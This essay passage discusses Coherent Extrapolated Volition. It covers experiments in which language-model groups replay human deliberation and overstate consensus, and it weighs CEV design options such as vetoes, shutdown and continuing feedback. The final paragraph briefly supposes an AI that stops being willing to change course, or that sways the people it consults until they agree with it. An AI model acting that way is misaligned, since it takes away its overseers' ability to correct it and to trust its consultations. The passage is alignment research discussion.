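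A wide base also includes people who want to harm others, and some ways of combining wishes would give them great power. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with an example in which people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Suppose that 1% of them would truly like to make everyone else's life hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. A 1% chance of hell is then as bad as the good future is good, so the others might concede everything to avoid the lottery. This is a strong reason to reject the bargaining rule, but a weaker reason to prefer a small base, since the designers could have such a person among them without knowing it.

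### Simulating the discussion with language models

To extrapolate people together, an AI has to predict how they would influence each other. The closest thing researchers can test today is a group of language models playing human participants. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with a real participant's pre-discussion answer.

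Of the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. Simulations of those groups reached full agreement 85.2% of the time in the model's chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode. Shao also compared simulated participants who could see each other's messages with others who could not, which is close to the choice between extrapolating people together and separately.

| Simulated participants | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on a wrong answer |
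|---|---|---|
| Chat mode, messages hidden | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat mode, messages visible | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages hidden | 91.0% | 0% |
| Reasoning mode, messages visible | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, discussion doubled the share of groups that agreed on the right answer, but it increased the share that agreed on a wrong answer almost sevenfold. Of the unanimous groups, 37% were wrong when messages were visible, compared with 15% when messages were hidden.

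The reasoning mode may have succeeded because the famous puzzle was in its training data. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with ordinary words, 98.7% of the mode's groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

Simulated groups also agree too much when they discuss opinions. For *DEBATE*, Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025) recorded 2,788 Americans discussing 107 controversial topics in groups of four, then built simulated versions of the participants with seven language models. The simulated groups converged more than the human ones. Training models on the human discussions reduced the difference but did not remove the errors in how individuals changed their minds. In Shao's much smaller test, with 20 people discussing the ethics of AI in hiring, the simulated participants instead held on to their opinions too firmly. A developer therefore can't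 correct a simulation by subtracting a standard amount of agreement.

Language models don't reliably reproduce group polarization either. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built groups modeled on Moscovici and Zavalloni's experiment. Four simulated participants started at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, an average of +1.5. After discussion the average had moved by −0.09, a slight and uncertain shift toward the middle of the scale. The researchers then added instructions based on explanations of polarization, such as being easily persuaded by new arguments or caring about the question. None produced a clear increase. Participants told to say what they really thought talked two and a half times as much but ended near the same average.

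Other simulations have polarized. *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (2024) reports that simulated participants became more extreme when they mainly met opinions like their own. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites one study in which networks of language models drifted toward consensus unless researchers gave them a confirmation bias, and another in which polarization emerged in networks of thousands of models. The result evidently depends a good deal on the model and the setup.

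Agreement in a simulated panel may therefore reflect the language model more than the people it represents. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) warns that simulated debaters may converge on biased answers because they share training data and architecture, another case of correlated error. If a simulated group doesn't polarize, that is equally weak evidence that the real group wouldn't. These failures count against using today's simulated discussions to decide what an AI should value. They don't refute CEV, because a superintelligent AI might model people far better.

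### Design options and their costs

The experiments suggest several ways to reduce the risk. The simplest is to extrapolate each person's values separately, save the results, and only then model a discussion. If the separate and joint results differ, the AI treats the difference as spread. In the example of the five designers, it would compare 60 with 70 and hold back. However, it would also hold back when people had reached a better view by talking, as many of Shao's simulated groups did. This method also doesn't correct a mistake that all the members started with.

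The AI could also vary the order in which people hear arguments and who they hear them with. That would have exposed the conflict between 35 and 55. But it takes more computation, and it tempts designers to pick the version whose answer they like. Yudkowsky would allow them only about three attempts, because choosing among even three results gives them some influence over the future. Combining the results of every version avoids that choice but will often leave the AI with no clear answer.

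Adding people who sincerely disagree deals with the problem more directly, but a like-minded group that chooses them may leave out views it finds absurd. A random sample takes the choice away from the group, but it misses very small minorities and admits some malicious people. The AI will also act less often if there is more disagreement in the base, and people who urgently need its help could die as a result.

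Designers might instead give less weight to agreement that comes from a common source, much as correlated errors reduce the effective number of judges. This is reasonable when the AI is judging whether something is true, but nobody can measure the correlation on questions of value. The discount could also be unjust, because a million people with the same upbringing would count for less than a million with different upbringings, even though the AI will affect all of their lives.

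The like-minded group could have a veto instead of being the people whose values are extrapolated. In Arbital's version, the AI first extrapolates everyone, and the extrapolated contributors to the project then approve or reject the result without changing it. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the extrapolated people who would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to. If the contributors reject that result too, the AI shuts down. A veto limits the effect of the group's mistakes, but those mistakes can still block a good result. For example, Arbital's ancient Greeks might have vetoed a peaceful future.

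*SIAI CV critique*, a response to Yudkowsky's proposal, favors continuing interaction between the AI and humanity over having the AI compute a volition once, in advance. People could then object after seeing what the AI does, which would restore some of the feedback that forecasters get and moral theorists mostly lack. This approach works only if the AI stays willing to change course. The AI would also influence the people it consults, so after some years they might agree with it partly because of that influence.
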